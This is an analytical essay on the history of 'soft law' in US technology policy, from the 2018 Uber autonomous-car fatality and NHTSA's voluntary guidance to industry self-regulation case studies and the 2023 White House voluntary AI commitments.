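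The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for a second in such cases, and relied on the employee to respond. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The employee had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up only a second before the car hit and killed the woman. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car.

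The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list the federal guidance as a cause. The car had not violated any federal safety standard, even with the Volvo's emergency braking off, because no standard required emergency braking.

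Uber did not publish a safety self-assessment until November 2018, over seven months after the crash. When it resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, drove no faster than 25 miles an hour and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation, an updated version of the software braked in time to avoid the collision. Uber could have taken these precautions before the crash, but the voluntary scheme did not require it to, or assign an outside expert to ask why it had not.

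### Sixteen self-assessments

By November 2019 only 16 manufacturers and developers had filed a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone, so at least 46 permit holders had filed nothing. The next year, 23 of 66 California permit holders had filed, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The filers included large developers such as Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Zoox, so they probably accounted for a larger share of the industry's testing than of its companies.

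The assessments also varied in quality. Becic of the NTSB told FreightWaves that some were detailed and technical "while some are marketing brochures". The NTSB blamed this on voluntary reporting, brief guidance and the lack of any review. Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB member, said NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported.

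The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a self-assessment, and that it evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

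NHTSA had a point about finished driving systems, since there was no accepted test for them, as the NTSB acknowledged. But many of Uber's failures were in ordinary safety management, such as how many people sat in the car and whether anyone checked that they were watching the road. An inspector could have asked about those without a new way to measure computer vision.

Pennsylvania showed that officials could review companies' safety plans under a voluntary scheme. In July 2018 its transportation department began offering permits to companies that described their training, their safety measures and their plans for dealing with inattentive operators. Companies could test without a permit, but all six developers testing in the state applied, and officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. The state sent every application back for more documents or explanation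 before approving it. Six companies are a small group, and the NTSB doubted that a voluntary process would work everywhere. Still, Pennsylvania's scheme drew much fuller participation than NHTSA's voluntary scheme, in which officials gave no verdict on what companies submitted.

### The order to report crashes

Until 2021, NHTSA had no systematic way to learn about crashes involving automated vehicles. It relied on news reports, referrals from the police and others, and companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In June 2021 the agency used its existing legal powers to issue a standing general order, which its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced that August. The order required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes by a deadline. It covered both automated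 driving systems and the more common driver assistance systems, which still require a person to supervise the car.

The order was hard law, but NHTSA issued it quickly because it did not need a new statute or a full rulemaking. It also avoided the problem NHTSA had raised in 2020, since the agency could require companies to report crashes without first knowing how to measure the safety of a driving system. NHTSA says the order lets it follow up quickly, look for trends and open investigations. The reports are less useful for comparing companies, because a crash count does not show how many miles each company drove.

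In April 2025, the second Trump administration narrowed the order as part of a new framework for automated vehicles. The change took effect that June. NHTSA says it removed types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up or in which the automation was unlikely to have played much part, and that companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. Although the administration was committed to deregulation, it did not make reporting voluntary again.

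### What kept the voluntary schemes in check

Recall powers let NHTSA act without a standard for automated driving. The agency can investigate any vehicle it suspects of having a safety defect, even one that meets every written standard. Some states acted earlier in the process by requiring permits. California's rules for testing with a person in the car required operator training, earlier trials in controlled conditions and crash reports. Arizona required almost nothing in advance, but its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash.

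Liability worked as Thierer and Hagemann had expected in one respect, since Uber settled with members of the dead woman's family within two weeks. But responsibility did not shift entirely to the company. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, though they charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A settlement can also compensate a family without revealing much about what went wrong. In this case, it took an NTSB investigation to find that out.

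Several of these checks applied after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The penalty was possible only because crash reports had become compulsory. General Motors had published a safety self-assessment years before, and NHTSA had praised it for doing so.

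Recalls, lawsuits and reporting penalties mostly apply after a failure. They may make companies more careful in advance, but in March 2018 Uber was testing with poor safeguards despite the threat of recalls and lawsuits. Only permits gave officials a regular chance to question a testing plan before anyone was hurt.

### The position in 2026

The Department of Transportation published a new national strategy on 3 September 2026. Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy replaces the guidance series that began in 2016 and creates no binding obligations. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance to succeed the 2017 document. It should cover subjects that have become more pressing since, including remote operation, software updates sent to cars already on the road, and how cars behave around emergency crews. Defect investigations, recalls and crash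 reports remain compulsory.

The department is also planning what it calls "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would first ask for public comment on which driving skills to require and how to test them. By law the tests must be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle passes.

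Recent failures added to the pressure for standards. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In July, Morrison, whose agency can order recalls, informally told developers to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews.

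Some regulation is loosening at the same time. NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a human driver, and in 2026 it allowed the commercial use of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals for the first time. It now attaches a separate operating authorisation to these exemptions, which it can change, because it found that fixed conditions did not suit vehicles whose software keeps improving. A company might start with a small, slow service in one area and get permission to expand as its system improves. This is an unusual form of hard law, with some of the flexibility that Thierer and Hagemann attribute to soft law.

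### Replacement or supplement

In his 2020 article, Thierer calls it a mistake to see hard and soft law as an either-or choice. He describes them as "more symbiotic" and notes that soft law often develops in the shadow of hard law. Driverless cars fit this description, since the voluntary guidance dealt with the driving system while binding law covered the rest of the vehicle and gave officials ways to respond when the system failed. Drones fit it less well because the binding rules and the voluntary practices dealt with different harms, and the FAA's power to ground a careless pilot did little to protect a neighbour's privacy.

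Soft law did stand in for hard law on one important subject, how well an automated car must drive. From 2016 onwards, federal guidance took the place of a binding standard, and in September 2026 NHTSA had still not formally proposed one. The pacing problem only partly explains this. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argues that driverless cars suit regulation better than most uses of AI, because their failures can kill and they take at least as long to develop as a law or rule does. NHTSA had ten years to propose a driving standard, and in 2020 it turned down a request to start with something simpler.

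However, an early standard could have been a bad one. California required companies to report how often their automated systems disengaged and a person took over. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations, while a more cautious company would look worse. A federal rule using the same measure would have created the same incentive nationwide.

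In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme for automated vehicles and mandatory safety management systems, which are formal company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The programme would have preemptive authority, so it could displace state laws on the same subject. The extent of any preemption was still unsettled in August 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. If preemption covered state testing permits, it would remove the main check that applied before a crash, and the mandatory safety systems would have to replace that check.

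## 2018 to 2022: soft law becomes a general theory of governance

By 2018 federal agencies had issued voluntary guidance on driverless cars, drones, phone apps and medical devices, each time for reasons particular to that industry. Hagemann, Huddleston (then Skees) and Thierer argued in the law review article *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that these cases were part of one larger change. They described "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal arrangements that keep changing. They expected soft law to become the norm for a great many technologies and industries.

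In the Niskanen Center's *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, Hagemann compared soft law to the *mos maiorum*, the ancestral customs that ancient Romans treated as authoritative although nobody had enacted them. He thought American regulators were falling back on something similar because their formal procedures dated from a time when technology changed more slowly.

### Why hard law falls behind

The pacing problem is again the main cause. Huddleston illustrated it in her Hill article *Is 'soft law' the solution for tech policy problems?* by noting that the telephone took almost 50 years to reach half of American households and the mobile phone took five. Thierer added other causes in a 2020 article on information technology, written for an Arizona State University symposium on what soft law's history could teach about AI.

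Technologies no longer fit the categories in the statute book. Congress wrote separate rules for telephones, television and radio when these were separate machines. A smartphone now does the work of all three, along with dozens of other things, so a new law can be out of date almost as soon as it passes. Thierer thinks soft law copes better because it does not depend on fixed definitions.

Another cause is Congress. In a 2017 survey that Thierer cites, overwhelming majorities of senior congressional aides said that Congress was not equipped to perform its basic functions. Thierer (2022) returned to the subject in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He describes a crowding-out effect, in which a more pressing technology problem arrives by the time lawmakers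 begin to understand the last one. He also thinks many members prefer to hand hard questions to agencies so that they can blame the agencies when things go wrong.

Finally, companies can move. If one country restricts a product, its developers may take their work to another, a practice Thierer calls innovation arbitrage.

These causes differ in how well they support soft law. A company that would move abroad to escape a statute can ignore a voluntary code without moving, so innovation arbitrage is a reason to doubt both statutes and voluntary codes. The complaint about Congress is partly about American politics, since the European Union adopted a general data protection law in 2016, during the same period of rapid change, after Congress had twice declined to pass one. The argument about categories is more persuasive, but it applies mostly to laws that regulate a type of device. A general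 law against deceiving customers still applies when phones gain cameras.

### A long list and a qualified endorsement

Thierer's later book repeats a partial list from the 2018 article. The list includes informal negotiations and public education campaigns as well as codes, standards, certification and agency guidance. Hagemann, writing for the American Action Forum, says the three authors call the specific products of this system "soft criteria".

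The items on the list involve very different amounts of government power. A company can ignore a public education campaign at no risk, but it will think carefully before ignoring advice from an agency that can withdraw its licence. Such a broad definition made it easy to show that soft law was spreading. It is harder to show whether soft law works, since success with technical standards is little evidence that codes of conduct work.

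Hagemann and colleagues wrote that soft law would replace hard law "for better or worse", without claiming that it was good in itself. They discussed its drawbacks as well as its benefits and suggested ways to restrain the "greatest potential risks". Thierer was franker about the drawbacks in the 2020 article, calling soft law's informality "both its primary strength and greatest weakness". Participants can revise an informal code quickly, but they can also dispute its meaning, and nobody can be sure when the process has finished. He acknowledged complaints that multistakeholder talks leave people out, and that groups focused on one value, such as privacy, often feel that the others give it too little weight.

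Thierer usually recommended soft law only as the best option available, as his phrase "second-best" implies. But *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer's (2020) book from the Cato Institute, makes a stronger claim in one passage, that a flexible multistakeholder framework performs better than codified law when harms are "amorphous, speculative, or subjective". His article from the same year draws nearly the opposite lesson from experience, that soft law gets more lasting results on technical questions than on contested values. Both could be true if hard law does even worse on contested values. But Thierer does not compare soft law with hard law on any such question, and the failed talks on facial recognition fit the book's claim poorly.

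### What the case studies added

Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021) describes how Thierer prepared four case studies, on domain names, online content, privacy and cybersecurity, using dozens of interviews and extensive historical research. He had also taken part in some of the negotiations. Some of his best material came from cybersecurity.

Congress passed a law against unsolicited email in 2003, but it did little to reduce spam. Internet providers, hosting companies, domain registrars and university researchers did much of the practical work, sharing information about attacks and developing informal rules for dealing with them. In 2004 companies formed a working group against spam, malicious software and other abuse, which grew to more than 200 members. Thierer's former Mercatus colleague Eli Dourado called the general pattern "internet security without law".

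The government also contributed through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2014 the agency published a voluntary cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure such as power and transport, which it revised in 2018. Some insurers then charged lower premiums to companies that adopted the framework, and required good security practices as a condition of cover. Unlike most trade associations, insurers have their own reason to check whether a company is telling the truth about its security, because they pay if it is hacked.

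Companies also have other reasons to cooperate on security. Nearly every legitimate company wants fewer attacks, and a network that tolerates spammers causes trouble for neighbouring networks, which can block its traffic. The case shows that companies will cooperate without a statute, but Thierer gives no measure of how much their voluntary efforts reduced attacks.

Thierer also gives an example of hard law hindering soft law. In 2010, engineers and other specialists from companies and universities formed the Broadband Internet Technical Advisory Group to settle disputes over how internet providers manage traffic. The group issued many reports, but few people outside the field heard of it. The FCC was pursuing binding net neutrality rules on the same subject, and the political fight over them took up most of the attention. Thierer suggests the group might have been more effective if both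 sides had not been fighting for a complete legal victory, though he does not claim it would have settled the dispute.

### A bargain with responsible innovation

*Evasive Entrepreneurs* mainly defends people who build new things without waiting for the law to permit them, but in the sixth and seventh chapters Thierer tries to find common ground with responsible innovation. Members of this academic and policy movement, which is stronger in Europe than in the United States, want developers to consider a technology's ethical and social effects early in its design. René von Schomberg of the European Commission defined responsible innovation in 2011 as a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other's views on whether an innovation is acceptable, sustainable and desirable.

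Permissionless innovation favors experimenting before consulting society. Thierer argues that whether it conflicts with early consultation depends on what people mean by governance. If consultation leads to legal bans based on hypothetical harms, he considers it the precautionary principle and calls that a deal-breaker. He sees no conflict if it leads to design practices that companies adopt voluntarily, because developers can build privacy, safety and security into their products without asking anyone's permission to launch them.

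Supporters of responsible innovation would have to accept that informal methods may be the only way to get their values into products while the law lags behind. Supporters of permissionless innovation would have to stop dismissing responsible innovation as hostility to technology, and accept that existing agencies are not going away. Thierer calls soft law the "minimum necessary governance", a rough set of principles that can operate while people pursue formal rules, if those are still needed.

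Thierer lists several private codes to show that the bargain was already working. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, wrote its first ethical code in the early 1970s and last updated it in 2018. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers produced 263 pages of draft recommendations on ethical AI. The International Organization for Standardization set safety requirements for personal care robots in 2014. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to develop best practices, and it had grown to more than 80 members, including universities and civil society groups. Thierer also lists OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, and notes its concern that AI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

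Thierer believes such codes create expectations that can matter as much as law. That is plausible for a profession whose members depend on their reputation with each other. But he mainly describes what the codes contain and who wrote them, and gives little evidence that the codes changed any product.

The bargain also favors companies. Thierer recommends combining early ethical planning with remedies after the fact "as long as anticipatory efforts do not become formal regulatory proposals". Critics would therefore give up their main means of making companies comply in return for companies agreeing to listen. A supporter of responsible innovation might still accept if no law was likely to pass anyway, but would have much less reason to accept if they thought a good law could pass.

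Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed governance coordinating committees, which would bring governments, companies and civil society together to reconcile the many private codes in a field. Thierer thought the idea deserved more attention but asked who would sit on such a committee, who would pay for it, and how it would enforce anything across countries with different values.

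### The exception for catastrophe

Thierer also writes in the seventh chapter that "soft law cannot serve as a complete substitute for hard law," because some technologies can do serious damage that calls for closer regulation. He admits that he only sketches the theory of harm needed to identify these technologies. He repeats his earlier test for when precaution is justified and adds direct threats to life and limb to it.

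Most of this discussion responds to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford who studies existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argues that society cannot approach such risks by trial and error because it may not survive the first error. His argument directly challenges permissionless innovation, which relies on learning from mistakes. Thierer accepts that some prior restraints are necessary in these cases and cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as models. But he notes that the cost and difficulty of making such weapons may have limited their spread as much as the treaties did. A dangerous technology that was cheap and widely available would be much harder to control.

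He rejects Bostrom's proposals for global limits on dangerous information, which he considers unworkable, and for mass surveillance, which he considers a disaster in its own right. He sees more merit in Bostrom's proposals to restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, raise the chance of catching people who intend harm, and assess risks more carefully. He also thinks, as Bostrom had acknowledged, that codes of conduct for researchers can encourage a culture of safety.

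Thierer does not settle whether AI warrants precautionary regulation. In the book's sixth chapter he calls stories of killer machines and AI running amok "far-fetched fantasies" and says they should not guide policy. In the seventh he still thinks such scenarios far-fetched but includes them among risks that "might warrant some degree of precautionary regulation". His most concrete suggestion is that countries might limit lethal autonomous weapons by treaty.

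The 2022 report turns these ideas into three principles. Governance should include more than formal regulation, officials should concentrate on the most serious risks, and their methods should leave room for experiment. One method Thierer recommends is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before full release. Britain launched the first in 2016, for financial services. A sandbox gives regulators early information about a product, which a voluntary code usually does not.

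He also repeats that some technologies need immediate regulation and perhaps even prohibition. When critics insist that soft law is not enough, he writes, "In many instances they are correct." But he does not expect Congress to pass the hard law that he thinks the most dangerous cases need. He predicts the same result for AI bills as for those on privacy and driverless cars: "Lots of talk and little action."

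### Regulatory dark matter

Some of the sharpest criticism came from other free-market writers. Normally, an American agency that wants to bind companies must publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing a final version. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. Guidance avoids most of this because it technically binds nobody, and judges may refuse to hear a challenge for the same reason. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls such documents "regulatory dark matter". The institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* adds that they greatly outnumber both the laws Congress passes and the formal rules agencies write.

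Jerry Brito, one of the Mercatus writers who had opposed restricting drones in advance, made a related objection before the 2018 article. The legal scholar Tim Wu had argued in 2011 that an agency can sometimes regulate better by threatening companies than by writing a rule. Wu thought threats suited rapidly changing industries, where a formal rule might rest on poor information and last too long. Brito (2014) replied that the idea was wrong and dangerous to the rule of law. Wu's argument starts from much the same premise as the pacing problem, that technology moves too fast for rules. Officials can use that premise to justify either restraint or the informal exercise of power.

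Thierer's own history contains examples of informal power. For decades the FCC wrote to broadcasters to ask about programmes it disliked. It seldom revoked a licence, but losing one would have put a station out of business, so a letter was often enough to change what went on air. People in the industry called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". The practice let the agency influence speech that the First Amendment might have stopped it from regulating openly. More recently, the Food and Drug Administration has marked its guidance on medical device cybersecurity as non-binding, but companies tend to follow such guidance anyway to avoid trouble with the agency.

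The most direct reply to Huddleston's article in The Hill is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*. It concludes that the government should rigorously enforce rules that are truly necessary and leave other matters to trade associations and other voluntary bodies. It also questions whether slow government is a problem. Ride-sharing and home rental companies became popular before regulators could stop them, and many free-market advocates were glad. The institute nevertheless supports sandboxes and accepts that its allies may prefer soft law to formal rules where regulators have already caught up.

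Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer accept that informal power can be abused, but argue that soft law is coming anyway and that reform can limit its risks. Thierer also thinks the cleaner alternative of repealing old rules is unachievable. In the 2020 article he asks when advice becomes a threat and whether it is fair to hold companies to informal best practices, but he leaves both questions open.

This is a reasonable answer to the institute's claim that government must choose between a binding rule and silence. Agencies are unlikely to stop giving advice, and a company unsure how a law applies to its product may want some. But this answer offers little to a company that has already received a threat, since the company still has no formal decision to challenge. The complaint also remained current, as the Biden administration removed the limits that the first Trump administration had placed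 on agencies' use of guidance. In the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026), Mitchell Scacchi wrote that a Biden-era Justice Department rule lifting restrictions on guidance was still in effect. Scacchi wanted agencies to put all their guidance in searchable public collections and state clearly that it lacks the force of law.

### When self-regulation works

The dark matter objection assumes that companies obey soft law too readily, while other critics think companies hardly obey it. Researchers have tested compliance in several industries, and their results depend heavily on who checks it and what happens to companies that fail to comply.

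The broadest survey of soft law for AI is a database compiled by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant at Arizona State University. It contains 634 programmes from around the world, including principles, standards, professional codes and government strategies, published between 2001 and 2019. Most appeared after 2016, which supports one part of Thierer's account, that organisations could produce soft law on AI quickly. Only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing their recommendations. Some of the others may have had private arrangements, and some organisations may never have used the mechanisms they announced.

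The Arizona State symposium that included Thierer's case studies also published a less favourable assessment of soft law. In *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, examined three established private schemes: one certifies companies' systems for managing their environmental effects, another certifies sustainably managed forests, and the third rates the energy efficiency of buildings. He found that soft law has considerable appeal in theory but can be "quite limited in what it actually achieves". These schemes had formal standards and certification, which many technology codes lack.

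The chemical industry is a closer test of whether members of a voluntary scheme behave better than other companies. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme committed them to codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with nearby communities. In its first decade, however, members reported on their own progress, and the association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

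In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care's effect on pollution. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They compared more than 3,000 plants with others of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. The industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records for their sector were also more likely to take part. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. TRUSTe's privacy seal had attracted weak applicants for a similar reason.

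Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, they found that it substantially reduced accidents. Companies have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which are visible, expensive and damaging to the whole industry. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and a voluntary code does less to change a company's incentives to reduce it. The trade association eventually began requiring outside auditors to certify its members' management systems.

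The best-known success of industry self-governance is in nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to mislead. They grade the plant, and the institute discusses the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know it.

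The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Utilities cooperated mainly because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, hence the title. They also served separate territories and seldom competed for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they learned. The industry's mutual insurer took the institute's assessments into account when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its supervision at the same time, so the institute was not solely responsible for the decline.

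Even this institute needed government backing. For several years it warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left.

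The nuclear case is hard to reconcile with the dark matter objection. Self-regulation worked in that industry partly because a powerful agency backed it, and Thierer writes that the threat of hard law can discourage the worst behaviour and get companies to negotiate. For critics such as Brito, such informal pressure is the problem. The nuclear regulator at least had published powers and formal procedures, and when it closed Peach Bottom it issued an order that the company could contest. Legal pressure can therefore support an industry's code without vague threats from officials, but only if legislators have already given an agency the necessary authority.

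### The movement's own conditions

Thierer's general lessons from the case studies do not include outside inspection or penalties for breaking a code, the features that most clearly separate the nuclear programme from the early years of Responsible Care. He does mention certifiers, insurers and courts elsewhere as useful supports. Between them, he and Hagemann state these conditions for good soft law:

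- The participants should address a narrow question, preferably a technical one, and agree on reasonable measures of success.
- They should have something at stake and be willing to compromise, and everyone else should be able to comment.
- Most meetings and all major decisions should be public, although negotiators may need some private discussion.
- A large problem may need an organisation big enough to administer the code, as console makers helped to do for game ratings.
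- The participants should keep revising the code as the technology changes.
- Consumer protection law, product liability and other remedies should remain available when the code fails.
- Administrative oversight should restrain agencies that abuse their informal power.
- Legislators should consider hard law for the gravest risks, those that meet Thierer's test for precaution.

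## 2023 and 2024: the advice is applied to AI, and developers make voluntary promises

Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Thierer (2023) applied the theory of soft law to AI in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the R Street Institute. Politicians and academics were proposing a federal robotics commission, an agency that would approve algorithms as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and compulsory assessments of AI systems. Thierer replied that voluntary methods were already filling the governance gap and that Congress would probably not pass a comprehensive law.

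He agreed with many precautionary proposals that developers should build ethical safeguards into a system from the start, and that people should stay "in the loop" at critical stages so that they can correct it. He called these wise principles but did not want regulators to impose them through detailed rules. He also thought developers should aim to reduce algorithmic risks, since nobody could eliminate them, and he expected a good deal of trial and error.

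### The voluntary tools

Thierer started with ethical codes, which had multiplied since 2016. He cited a Swiss survey of 84 AI codes that found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Trade associations and companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft had published similar guidelines. Thierer thought such codes did much to encourage the leading developers to act responsibly. Small companies were further behind, and in a 2022 survey of 225 AI start-ups, 58 percent had a set of AI principles.

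Companies can easily agree on principles, because they can endorse fairness without changing a product. Thierer recognised that the codes next had to be put into practice, and he looked to professional standards, audits and impact assessments to do this. Standards bodies and professional societies would turn general values into working methods, and companies would employ people trained to apply them, much as they had come to employ privacy specialists. In an audit, experts examine a system for problems such as bias or weak security. In an impact assessment, the developer describes a system's likely effects, usually before releasing it.

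Thierer opposed burdensome or inflexible mandates for audits and assessments. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the previous Congress, would have created a federal office to oversee mandatory impact assessments. In a 2022 essay, Thierer had compared such proposals to the environmental impact statements that federal law requires for major projects. Early statements were sometimes shorter than ten pages, but the average statement had grown to more than 600 pages and took about four and a half years to complete. His concern about growing paperwork is fair, but when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had with the websites that bought its privacy seal.

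The federal government had also just published voluntary guidance. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had written the voluntary cybersecurity framework nine years earlier, released the AI Risk Management Framework. Its four headings are govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (identify the risks of a particular use), measure (test for them) and manage (decide what to do about the results). NIST does not check whether companies follow the framework, nor does it define how much risk is too much. This suits Thierer's approach, since one document can serve both a hospital and a bank, but each still decides for itself how much risk to accept.

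Thierer's list of soft law was even broader than in his earlier work, and included insurance, reputation, pressure from journalists and campaigners, and "ongoing innovation and competition within markets". Competition can make products safer when customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. But it can also put a company at a disadvantage if it delays a release to do more testing, and AI developers later gave this as a reason for weakening their promises.

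### What was left for government

In Thierer's plan, government would mainly bring people together. He proposed that NIST and the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had run the talks on mobile apps and facial recognition, form a standing working group on AI. The group would convene companies, critics and officials to negotiate best practices whenever a new problem appeared. Officials could also teach the public about AI, which he thought would reduce fear of it.

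As in his earlier work, he relied on existing law to deal with failures, through consumer protection agencies, the courts and product recalls. He thought government should use these powers before adding new rules or agencies. He conceded that some further restrictions in advance "may eventually become more necessary", but firmly opposed making them the default.

His case study was driverless cars, where recall powers backed up voluntary guidance. Those powers are harder to apply to AI models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights for download, it cannot get every copy back.

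### Catastrophic risk and licences

Most of the codes in Thierer's study dealt with problems such as bias, privacy and transparency. In the spring of 2023, public debate turned to whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

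Thierer opposed both. A licence is the clearest form of the precautionary principle, and he argued that a licensing agency would add costs that established companies could afford more easily than smaller rivals. He was therefore not reassured when OpenAI, and later Microsoft, supported licences.

He dealt with the gravest risks in another R Street study that June, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He thought bans and pauses were futile because many countries would not give up AI while their adversaries were developing it. He considered a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He preferred continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, together with soft law and international agreements against some malicious uses.

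This is a serious objection to a worldwide pause, which would require countries that distrust each other to verify that nobody was cheating. It is less persuasive against domestic rules, since governments often regulate dangerous industries that have foreign competitors. It also does not show that a company would be wrong to hold back its own dangerous model, although the company would face a similar problem with its rivals.

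### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would have people inside and outside the company try to make their models behave dangerously (red-teaming), and would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came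 into force.

The promises applied to fewer models than the announcement suggested. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it exempted every product then on the market. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

It also left the hardest decisions to the companies. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect a decision to release them. The companies also agreed to release weights "only when intended", without saying how they would decide. Meta was already giving away some of its most advanced models while most of the others kept theirs closed, so the White House might have lost a signatory if the wording had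 been more specific.

The White House commitments lacked a narrow question and agreed measures of success, which were among the lessons Thierer had drawn from earlier codes. They did prompt some cooperation. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien could not yet tell whether the commitments would lead to regulation or get in its way.

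### How market-oriented writers reacted

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington research group that favours light regulation of technology, welcomed the commitments using the movement's own language. Castro and Omaar described them as a soft law approach that officials could create and refine much faster than a statute. They urged the administration to persuade its allies, above all the European Union, to take the same approach and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the proposed EU AI Act. They were right about speed, as the White House had a text within eight months of ChatGPT's release, while the European Union had been working on its law since 2021 and did not adopt it until 2024.

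Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, thought the agreement was voluntary in name only. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, they asked why willing companies would need to travel to the White House to make a promise. They suspected that officials had offered concessions to companies that signed or threatened those that might refuse, though they gave no evidence of a particular threat. Harold Furchtgott-Roth had been a commissioner at the FCC, which had practised "regulation by raised eyebrow", the use of informal pressure to influence companies without issuing formal rules.

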